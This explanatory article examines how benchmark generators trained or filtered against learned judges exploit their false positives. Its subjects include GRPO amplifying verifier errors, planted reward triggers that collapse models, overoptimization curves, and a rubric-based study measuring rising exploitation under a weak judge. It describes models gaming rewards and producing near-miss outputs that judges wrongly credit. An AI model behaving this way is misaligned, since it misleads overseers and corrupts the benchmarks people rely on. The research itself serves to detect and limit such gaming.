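# How generators exploit learned verifiers, and what this does to benchmarks judged by language models

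## Generators, learned verifiers and benchmarks built with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which researchers compare AI models. Each question has an answer key, and a scoring rule turns a model's response into a mark. For years people wrote most of the questions, including the 8,500 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Having people write the questions has become expensive. To keep challenging the best models, researchers now have to find competition champions, professors and research mathematicians, as Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask-E*. So language models increasingly write the questions, and other language models decide which ones to keep.

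The generator is the model that writes the items, each of which is a question with its answer key or scoring rule. The learned verifier is the model that accepts or rejects them. It may be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model working from a prompt, which is usually called a judge. Hand-written rules can also do some checking, but they are brittle. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". A learned verifier can handle such variation, but its mistakes don't come from a written rule and are hard to list in advance.

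Those mistakes matter more once the generator's success consists in getting its items accepted, because anything the verifier wrongly accepts then counts as success.

### One faulty question, from draft to published score

Suppose a developer asks a generator for a probability question and receives this one: "A bag holds five red balls and three blue ones. Mira takes out a ball, notes its colour, and takes out another. What is the probability that both are red?" The answer key gives 25/64. The worked solution assumes that Mira puts the first ball back, so the chance of red is 5/8 both times. But the question doesn't say she does. If she keeps it out, a red first draw leaves four red balls and three blue, and the answer is 5/14.

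The item now goes to a judge, which solves the problem, also assuming the ball is put back, and gets 25/64. This matches the answer key, so the judge accepts the item.

Experiments on questions with missing premises suggest that this slip is at least plausible. The examples in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) include reasoning models that write at great length about an incomplete problem and then answer from an assumption of their own, where simpler models soon point out the gap. The later *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes or disturbs premises in six ways and scores whether a model asks for the missing information, gives a conditional answer or abstains. No model it lists does well on all six. Several do better when a number is missing, but disturbed qualifiers remain difficult. Mira's question is of this harder kind, because it includes every number and lacks only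 a phrase. Both papers test models as solvers, though, and a judge prompted to look for gaps might catch more of them.

After the developer publishes the benchmark, one model under test answers 5/14 with a correct derivation, and the scoring rule marks it wrong. Another model asks whether the ball goes back into the bag and also gets no marks. A third makes the same assumption as the generator and gets full marks. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the 2,500-question Humanity's Last Exam, describes how faulty items can penalise valid answers that the question's author did not foresee and reward answers that match a wrong key. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

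Mira is invented, but the same fault is fairly common in real benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One item asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a standard model of interacting spins, but doesn't give the formula that defines the energy. Physicists use two conventions for that formula, which lead to answers that differ by a factor of four. The auditors fixed the item by adding the formula.

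A small share of flawed items can change a model's rank considerably. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of GSM8K's problems had breaking errors. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, put the invalid share at about 5 per cent, and report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second after the benchmark was revised.

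### Faults in the question, the key and the scoring rule

A valid item is well posed and has a correct key or scoring rule. Mira's item is invalid because its question is not well posed. *QuestBench* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose wording allows several readings, from underspecified ones, which may have a single reading but lack information needed to solve them. An example of an underspecified question is how many eggs Janet has left if she had some and ate one.

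Other items have a sound question but a wrong answer key. Truong and colleagues found a medical item whose keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, which contradicts basic physiology. Sometimes the question and key are both sound, but the scoring rule rejects a correct response. One physics item in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asks for the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic scorer compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. In GSM8K, one grader accepted $7 but marked $7.00 wrong.

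These faults should be kept separate because a verifier that sees only the question and the key is unlikely to detect a bad scoring rule. That fault becomes visible when responses come in, which is why Truong and colleagues call it the most costly kind to detect. The remedies also differ. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) rewrote underspecified questions in full, left the keys unchanged, and found that scores rose consistently, so many of the supposed model errors had come from the wording.

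Ansari and colleagues sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. They traced 194 to the question or the answer key and 95 to the grader. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. These proportions do not carry over to whole benchmarks, because for four of the six benchmarks the auditors looked only at questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt. They also do not measure what AI generators do, because people wrote much of the material.

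### False positives, false negatives and blind spots

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a faulty output, which then enters the benchmark, and a false negative when it rejects a sound one, which wastes a good question. The false-positive rate is the share of faulty outputs that the verifier accepts. This differs from the share of accepted outputs that are faulty, which also depends on how often the generator writes faulty ones (the next section has the formulas).

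The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because checking happens twice. The judge's acceptance of Mira's flawed question is a false positive about an item. Months later, the scoring rule applies the answer key exactly as written and rejects the correct answer, 5/14, which is a false negative about an answer.

How a judge's errors are distributed matters as much as how often they occur. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi, separates random errors from systematic ones. If a judge accepts one faulty item in ten at random, a generator can learn nothing from those errors. Another judge might have the same overall error rate but catch wrong arithmetic reliably and accept almost every question that omits whether a drawn ball is put back, which gives the generator a pattern to find. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive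 exploitable when the model in training can produce its trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

A blind spot is a recognisable kind of faulty output that a given verifier regularly accepts. A generator exploits a blind spot when optimisation shifts it towards outputs of that kind. This requires no intention to deceive, since a generator can gradually start omitting conditions only because items without them pass more often.

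### Filter and reward

Developers use verifiers in two ways when creating benchmarks. They can use a verifier as a filter, which sorts finished items without changing the generator, or as a reward, which changes what the generator writes next. In practice, the pressure on the generator varies, and three levels cover most of what developers do.

The mildest way to use a learned verifier is to generate items once and filter them. *BenchBench* (2026) did this and kept 14,893 of 16,669 items. Some faulty items will pass the filter, but filtering does not lead the generator to produce more of them.

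A generator comes under pressure to satisfy the judge when it revises its output until the judge accepts. Its weights stay fixed, but its prompt now includes the judge's objections. If the judge objects that a question is unclear, the generator might add the missing phrase, or it might leave the question alone and add a confident sentence to the worked solution. The judge may accept either change, and the acceptance rate does not distinguish them. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that feeds past verdicts into later prompts for school test items. Its judge passed 97.8 per cent of 9,074 items. Three outside judges agreed only weakly with that judge, and no better with one another, so Chen and colleagues interpret the figure as "throughput past one gate" and make no claim about the defect rate.

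The strongest pressure on a verifier comes from training a generator to win its acceptance or searching the generator's outputs for ones it will accept. Search means writing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Unlike a filter, which keeps everything above a threshold, search keeps only the extreme, which may reflect either unusual quality or an unusual mistake by the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021 with solutions to arithmetic problems. With the generator unchanged, picking the top-scoring solution worked better as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to work worse. They attributed the decline to solutions that fooled the verifier.

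### Reinforcement learning and the group comparison

Training for acceptance usually means reinforcement learning, which requires no examples of good outputs. The model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable.

However, a score such as 0.6 is hard to use without knowing what the model normally achieves on the same task. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources and now underlies many of the experiments on reasoning models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It reinforces outputs that score above the average and makes those below it less likely.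 The original experiments drew 64 outputs for each question and took the scores from a learned reward model.

Suppose a developer gives a question generator the same instruction eight times, and the judge accepts two of the eight items. Each accepted item scores 1 and each rejected item scores 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score, which gives 0.75 for accepted items and −0.25 for rejected ones. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, to get roughly +1.7 and −0.6. If one of the accepted items is valid and the other is Mira's, both receive +1.7, because the calculation uses only the judge's scores. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", which includes false positives.

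Faulty items become more common when the habit that produces them passes the judge more often than the alternative. Rewarding faulty and valid items equally is not enough by itself. Suppose that only 40 per cent of attempts at a hard and complete question pass, because such questions are difficult to write and many attempts contain slips that the judge catches. If questions with a missing condition look hard, read smoothly and pass 80 per cent of the time, they will score above their group's average more often, and training will move the generator towards them. GRPO also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which can slow this movement but restrains good changes as well as bad ones. The pressure stops only when all outputs in a group earn the same reward, because every difference from the average is then zero. A generator whose items all pass therefore learns nothing further,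 whether or not the items are valid.

### Optimising answers and optimising questions

Most experiments on this subject train models to answer questions. In the standard setup that Gupta and Joshi describe, the prompt and a reference answer exist beforehand, the model produces responses, and the verifier compares each response with the reference. The reference may occasionally be wrong, but the model being trained did not write it.

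A generator of benchmark items writes the question and the answer key together, so the verifier has no independent answer to compare with the key. It has to use a substitute, such as solving the question itself or checking whether several attempts agree. In the benchmark that Pratt and colleagues built to test question writing, a separate model solves each question three times, and a question counts only if all three answers agree. Mira's question would pass this check if the solver put the ball back in every attempt, because the three answers would agree.

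The group comparison works the same way whether the outputs are answers or questions, so there is good reason to expect exploitation in both, but the rate in one may not predict the rate in the other. Some exploits in answer training are very crude. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. People would soon notice a fault that obvious in a published exam question. The greater concern in benchmark creation is faults that a hurried human reader would also miss, and experiments on answers provide little evidence of how easily a generator finds them.

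A model that learns to fool its verifier with bad answers becomes worse, and an ordinary test with a correct answer key can reveal this. If a generator instead learns to fool the verifier with bad questions, the benchmark built from them is flawed, and the scores of every model tested on it are unreliable.

No known study has trained a generator on a learned verifier's verdicts, published its items as a benchmark, and then measured by independent means how many are faulty. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close in *CoDiQ*. They used GRPO to reward a generator for questions that other models rated as solvable and increasingly difficult, and they warn of "fake hard" questions that are actually ill-defined. But they released the resulting 44,000 question sequences as training material for other models rather than as a benchmark.

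## How optimisation multiplies a verifier's false positives

Even without a direct measurement, we can estimate how badly optimisation could contaminate a benchmark. The calculation uses three numbers: v, the share of the generator's drafts that are valid; T, the share of valid drafts that the verifier accepts; and F, the verifier's false-positive rate.

### The faulty share of accepted items

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are valid (v = 0.8). The verifier accepts 95 per cent of the valid drafts (T = 0.95) and 10 per cent of the faulty ones (F = 0.1). That makes 760 valid items and 20 faulty ones, so about 2.6 per cent of the accepted items are faulty. In general, the valid share of accepted items is

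vT / (vT + (1 − v)F).

This is an application of Bayes' rule. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for the accuracy of a model that keeps drawing answers until an imperfect verifier accepts one.

Now suppose optimisation changes the generator but not the verifier. Only half of the new drafts are valid, and the faulty ones are more often of kinds the verifier misses, so F rises to 0.4. The verifier accepts 475 valid items and 200 faulty ones, so almost 30 per cent of accepted items are now faulty.

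The increase is so large because the effects of the two changes multiply. The accepted pool contains (1 − v)/v × F/T faulty items for every valid one. The fall in v quadruples the first fraction and the rise in F quadruples the second, so together they multiply the ratio of faulty to valid items by sixteen. Either change alone would bring the faulty share to 9.5 per cent.

These numbers are only an illustration. In them the acceptance rate falls from 78 to 67.5 per cent, and a generator rewarded only for acceptance has no reason to move in that direction. It would need a second incentive, such as the reward for difficulty that Peng and colleagues used in CoDiQ, because valid questions are harder to write when they also have to be difficult. For the acceptance rate to stay at 78 per cent with half the drafts faulty, F would have to reach 0.61. Then 39 per cent of the accepted items would be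 faulty, and a developer who monitored only the acceptance rate would not notice the change.

F can also rise without any training against the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Errors were harder to detect when a stronger model had written the solution. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that the share of wrong solutions a verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the generator got stronger, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If those rates applied to benchmark items and T stayed at 0.95, a better generator that cut its faulty drafts from 20 to 10 per cent would still slightly raise the share of faulty items among those accepted, from 7.8 to 8.8 per cent.

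An earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seems to contradict this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests through a much more thorough set, and those written by weaker models failed more often. But this failure rate is the faulty share of accepted outputs, which depends on v as well as F, and weaker models write more faulty programs to begin with. The verifiers were also test suites written by people, which may miss different errors than a language model would.

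### Selecting for difficulty

A benchmark that every model passes is of little use, so developers often keep the items that the tested models fail. Suppose that these models fail 10 per cent of valid items and 90 per cent of faulty ones, since a correct answer to a question with a wrong key counts as a failure. Before optimisation, this selection keeps 76 of the 760 valid items and 18 of the 20 faulty ones.

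| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share of drafts (v) | 80% | 50% |
| Valid drafts accepted (T) | 95% | 95% |
| Faulty drafts accepted (F) | 10% | 40% |
| Faulty share of accepted items | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| Faulty share after difficulty selection | 19.1% | 79.1% |

Selecting for difficulty multiplies the ratio of faulty to valid items by nine, whatever that ratio was before. The 10 and 90 per cent figures are assumptions, but a strong effect is plausible because most apparent model errors in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues were faults in the question, answer key or grader.

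The calculation also assumes that, among valid items, those the verifier accepts are as likely to defeat the tested models as those it rejects, and that the same holds among faulty items. This independence assumption could fail in either direction.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept correct solutions less often when the problem is hard, while their ability to catch wrong ones shows no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 49 per cent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. If a verifier rejected the hard valid items at the same 49 per cent rate, 41 of them would survive instead of 76, and the faulty share before optimisation would rise from 19 to 31 per cent.

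However, the verifier and the tested models may make the same mistakes. A tested model that assumes, like the judge, that Mira put the ball back gets full marks on her question, so selecting for difficulty would tend to remove the question. If the tested models failed accepted faulty items only half the time, the faulty share before optimisation would be 12 per cent.

### Drafting until something passes

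Generating a draft is cheap, so a developer can ask for a hundred and use one. Let q be the chance that any one draft is both faulty and accepted. The chance that N independent drafts all avoid this is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

A generator that samples enough drafts is likely to come across even a rare blind spot. If each draft independently has a 1 per cent chance of hitting one (q = 1 per cent), the chance that at least one of 100 drafts does so (N = 100) is about 63 per cent. With 64 drafts, the number that the original GRPO experiments sampled for each question, it is 47 per cent.

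The consequences depend on what the developer does with the drafts. If the developer publishes the first draft that passes, the risk that it is faulty stays at 2.6 per cent in the example, however many attempts are made. Stroebl and colleagues emphasise that because more attempts do not reduce this risk, accuracy has a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. If the developer publishes the draft with the highest score, a single faulty draft that outscores all the valid ones will be published instead of them. In reinforcement learning, even one accepted faulty draft gives the training procedure a fault to reinforce.

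The formula assumes that every draft carries the same risk. If q is instead 10 per cent for one topic in ten and zero for the rest, the average is still 1 per cent. But 100 drafts on a randomly chosen topic then produce at least one false positive only about one time in ten, because this happens only on the risky topics, where it is almost certain.

Some topics are risky because valid questions about them are hard to write. If only 5 per cent of drafts on a topic are valid, and T and F are 0.95 and 0.1 as before, two thirds of the accepted items are faulty. Getting one item accepted takes seven drafts on average, compared with 1.3 when 80 per cent are valid. An item that passes after a long run of rejections is therefore more likely to be faulty.

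Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming tasks. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted up to 8 for a faulty one that passed the tests, and counted zero if nothing passed. Even with no penalty for computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the tasks that needed more attempts were also more prone to false positives. When the model was weak and the penalty for errors was high, the best choice could be to make no attempts. A benchmark developer might likewise do better to abandon a topic after a few rejections than to keep trying until the topic's quota is full.

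### How far a stricter threshold helps

Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers F but also T. Plotting T against F for every possible threshold gives the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the part of this curve near F = 0 determines how clean the accepted pool can become. If some valid items score higher than every faulty one, a strict enough threshold leaves only valid items. Otherwise T and F approach zero together, and the valid share approaches

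sv / (sv + 1 − v),

where s is the slope of the curve at zero. A slope of 20 means that, among the very highest scores, the verifier admits 20 per cent of the valid drafts for every 1 per cent of the faulty ones. With v = 0.8 the valid share then cannot exceed 98.8 per cent.

A blind spot can produce this kind of limit. Suppose that 80 per cent of drafts are valid, and that 1 per cent omit a necessary condition but receive the same scores as valid drafts. All other faulty drafts score lower. A stricter threshold can remove those, but it still leaves one draft with a missing condition for every 80 valid ones. If optimisation raises the share of drafts with a missing condition to 30 per cent and lowers the valid share to 50 per cent, at least 37.5 per cent of accepted drafts will be faulty, however strict the threshold.

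A trial with a lenient threshold will not show where the limit is. Dorner and colleagues show that two verifiers can perform identically under light filtering and then diverge completely under stricter filtering. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy when choosing the best of up to three answers, but their accuracies differed when there were more answers to choose from. The same theoretical limit applies to choosing the best of N outputs. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring outputs are less often correct than lower-scoring ones. This fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

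A related result holds for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal trained generator produces only outputs that the verifier accepts, in the same proportions as the original generator did. In the running example, 2.6 per cent of its drafts would be faulty, and filtering them again with the same verifier would remove none of them. The faulty share would rise to 30 per cent only if training favoured some accepted outputs over others.

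### Random errors and errors a generator can learn

How far training shifts the generator towards faulty items depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or follow a pattern.

With random errors, a valid item earns an average reward of T and a faulty item earns F. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so only the difference T − F affects learning. This difference, called Youden's J, equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the first example, J is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the verifier's errors weaken the learning signal by 15 per cent, but the signal still favours valid items.

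Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does over the course of training. If p is the share of bad outputs, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad outputs gradually disappear, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is zero there is no systematic change, and if it is negative the bad outputs take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards at random, accuracy switched from rising to falling as J passed zero.

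A model can still learn when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent for clean rewards. But J alone does not determine the result. Another model collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4. In the Python experiments, at the same J of 0.3, accuracy was 14.6 per cent when most errors were false positives and 16.0 per cent when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 per cent for clean rewards.

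The equation above uses one acceptance rate for all bad outputs, which can hide differences between kinds of fault. Suppose that 20 of the 200 faulty drafts in the first example omit a condition and always pass, while the other 180 never pass. F is still 0.1 and J is still 0.85, but drafts that omit a condition now pass more often than valid ones, which pass 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose the developer repeatedly retrains the generator on its accepted items, and each time it reproduces their mix of valid and faulty kinds. At first there are 40 valid items for every one with a missing condition. The faulty items gain on the valid ones by about 5 per cent per round and outnumber them after 72 rounds. The change can be much faster if the questions have to be hard. At the acceptance rates assumed earlier for hard questions, 40 per cent for valid items and 80 per cent for those with a missing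 condition, the faulty items outnumber the valid ones in the sixth round. J is also positive for hard questions, at 0.32.

Random errors don't give any kind of faulty item this advantage. The example is much simpler than real training, where acceptance rates change as the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi note that there is still no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the analysis of random errors.

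### A controlled test with planted errors

The best direct comparison comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. Then they planted errors in the checker. One version accepted a random half of all wrong answers. Others accepted any response containing a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. After training, the researchers tested the models on 500 new problems with an exact checker.

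| Checker used in training | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm, even at a rate of 50 per cent. Rewarding the word "python" destroyed the skill, leaving Qwen far below the 20.6 per cent it had scored before training. The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result, rather than just adding the word to an ordinary solution. When "Certainly" was rewarded, they put the word in front of a mostly normal calculation. They soon received full reward for every response, so they learned nothing more from training, but they kept their ability to do arithmetic.

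Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, which measures whether responses containing the trigger are better or worse than average for the same problem, as judged by the exact checker. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Phrases associated with better responses led to a plateau. Phrases associated with worse responses led to collapse if they were common at the start, and usually faded away if they were rare. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of initial responses, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of initial responses, and accuracy reached 89 per cent.

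A model can also exploit a trigger only if it sometimes produces it. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. The trigger must work reliably enough, too. When "python" was accepted only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. This is probably because correct answers always passed, so as the models improved, trying to answer correctly earned more reward on average than writing "python".

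This result is less reassuring for benchmark generation. If valid hard questions pass only 40 per cent of the time, a trick that works half the time still passes more often than they do. In the retraining example, the trick would come to dominate after 17 rounds instead of six.

A verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to how much damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether above or below it, and then narrowed this to answers on one side only. The narrower rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, probably because it led the models to err consistently in one direction.

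All these errors were planted by hand in an arithmetic task, and errors that occur naturally need not grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a public set of programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the result, these false positives inflated the training reward, but their share did not grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on other problems did not suffer. The errors came from weak tests for particular tasks, and a model that answers questions cannot choose its tasks. A model that writes questions can often choose its topics and question types, so it can learn to write more of those its judge is weak on. Errors that are harmless in answer training might therefore become exploitable. Training against real judges has already produced exploitation as severe as in the arithmetic experiments.

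### How much optimisation a verifier can withstand

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of too much optimisation before GRPO existed. It studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. This gives two scores to compare. The proxy reward comes from the verifier used to train the language model, and the reference reward comes from a stronger check kept out of that training.

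The proxy reward kept rising. The reference reward rose at first and then fell. For the method of picking the best of n answers, it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (More precisely, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gain is greatest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with up to 1,000 candidates and then used it successfully to predict results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

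They give two explanations that closely match the distinction between random and exploitable errors. If the proxy is the reference plus random noise, selection partly favours answers whose scores were raised by chance, but under their assumptions the reference reward still rises. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain a decline, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training, where its scores no longer track quality. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, held up better.

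Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model how the best achievable gain depends on K, the permitted KL divergence, and M, the number of comparisons the reward model learned from. In their model, the gain is proportional to the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Results from tests with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this rule closely.

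Because the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, doubling it takes roughly the square of the original number, for instance 100 million instead of 10,000. This restricts search less, because picking the best of n outputs moves the distribution by only about log n, so n can grow roughly in proportion to M. Both studies measured the average quality of answers, so their curves cannot be converted into a share of faulty benchmark items. They do suggest that a developer should limit the search according to how many labelled examples the verifier has learned from, but a judge that works only from a prompt has no such number on which to base the limit.

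## Training experiments with learned judges as reward

The researchers who trained models on decimal arithmetic knew every flaw in their checker because they had planted them all, and they used an exact program to determine which answers were right. Experimenters who train against a real judge have neither advantage, so they need a reference reward from a stronger check to tell whether the generator is exploiting the judge.

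### The same training under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and science questions. The rewards were based on rubrics, each a list of weighted criteria for one question. A rubric for a question about headaches might include "names two warning signs that need urgent care". The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

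The runs in each subject differed only in the judge. GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues first compared both judges' verdicts with those of a reference panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and most of its errors were false positives. In science it wrongly credited 20 per cent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4 per cent.

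The panel supplied the reference reward and the training judge the proxy reward.

A gap between the two rewards includes errors that the judge was already making before training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the generator was learning at each stage. Every 25 steps they had it answer the same 300 test questions, and they picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel members reject:

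exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39 per cent. A criterion does not count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

| | Weak judge, first to last measurement | Strong judge, range over training |
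|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the proxy reward rose steeply, but a growing share of the increase was false. The reference reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. Under the strong judge, the proxy and reference rewards rose together, although about a fifth of the new credits were wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

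This rate depends on the generator as well as the judge, like the faulty share of accepted items in the last section. It would rise even with a constant number of false credits if the generator ran out of real improvements. That can't be the whole explanation in medicine, because the reference reward fell rather than levelling off.

The panel members are language models too, and they may share the judges' blind spots. Tested against about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, they had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81, where 100 is perfect agreement. Human experts agree with each other about as often. But the strong judge also scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Exploitation grew under the weak judge but not under the strong one, although they differed by only four to six points on this ordinary accuracy test. Each setting was run only once, so some of the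 contrast could be luck.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that found a similar dividing line. Training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. They also cite an experiment in which training against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced outputs that fooled the reference judge as well.

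HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, provides a further check on the medical runs. Its grader was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member. The generator trained under the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The generator trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

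### What the judges let through

The judge wrongly gave credit 53,447 times across the four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarise why the judge had erred each time, then sorted the summaries into three types of roughly equal size.

In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of the criterion, such as one that names one warning sign when the criterion asks for two. In 35 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, as a judge does when it accepts Mira's question. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

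These proportions barely changed during training and barely differed between the two subjects or the two judges. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but they were of the same kinds. Training apparently led the generator to produce more of the near misses that the judge had been accepting all along, rather than to find a special trick. The two judges are very different yet make similar errors, which is a first hint that a second judge may miss what the first one missed.

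Unlike the crude exploits, these are faults that a hurried human reader could easily pass as well.

### A warning sign in the generator's own probabilities

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the generator's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they computed the probability that the generator assigns to each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token (a word or part of a word):

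gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric).

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the generator's answers without the rubric become much like those it would write with the rubric. This is a good target because the panel gave medical answers written with the rubric an average of about 0.81 throughout the weak run, while the ordinary answers never got above 0.38.

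Within each run, the gap rose and fell with the reference reward (correlations were between 0.91 and 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore have used the gap to stop training close to the highest reference reward. The proxy reward couldn't be used this way under the weak judge, because it peaked at or near the last step in every run.

This signal could be hard to use for a question generator. The gap does not identify which outputs are faulty. If the developer put the acceptance criteria into the generator's prompt from the start, there is also no second condition to compare.

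### A better judge did not repair an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward poor answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model from the strong-judge run with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 overall.

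One possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, while less than 9 per cent concerned things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the answers grew to almost three times their original length and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. A long answer meets more criteria but also has more room for mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

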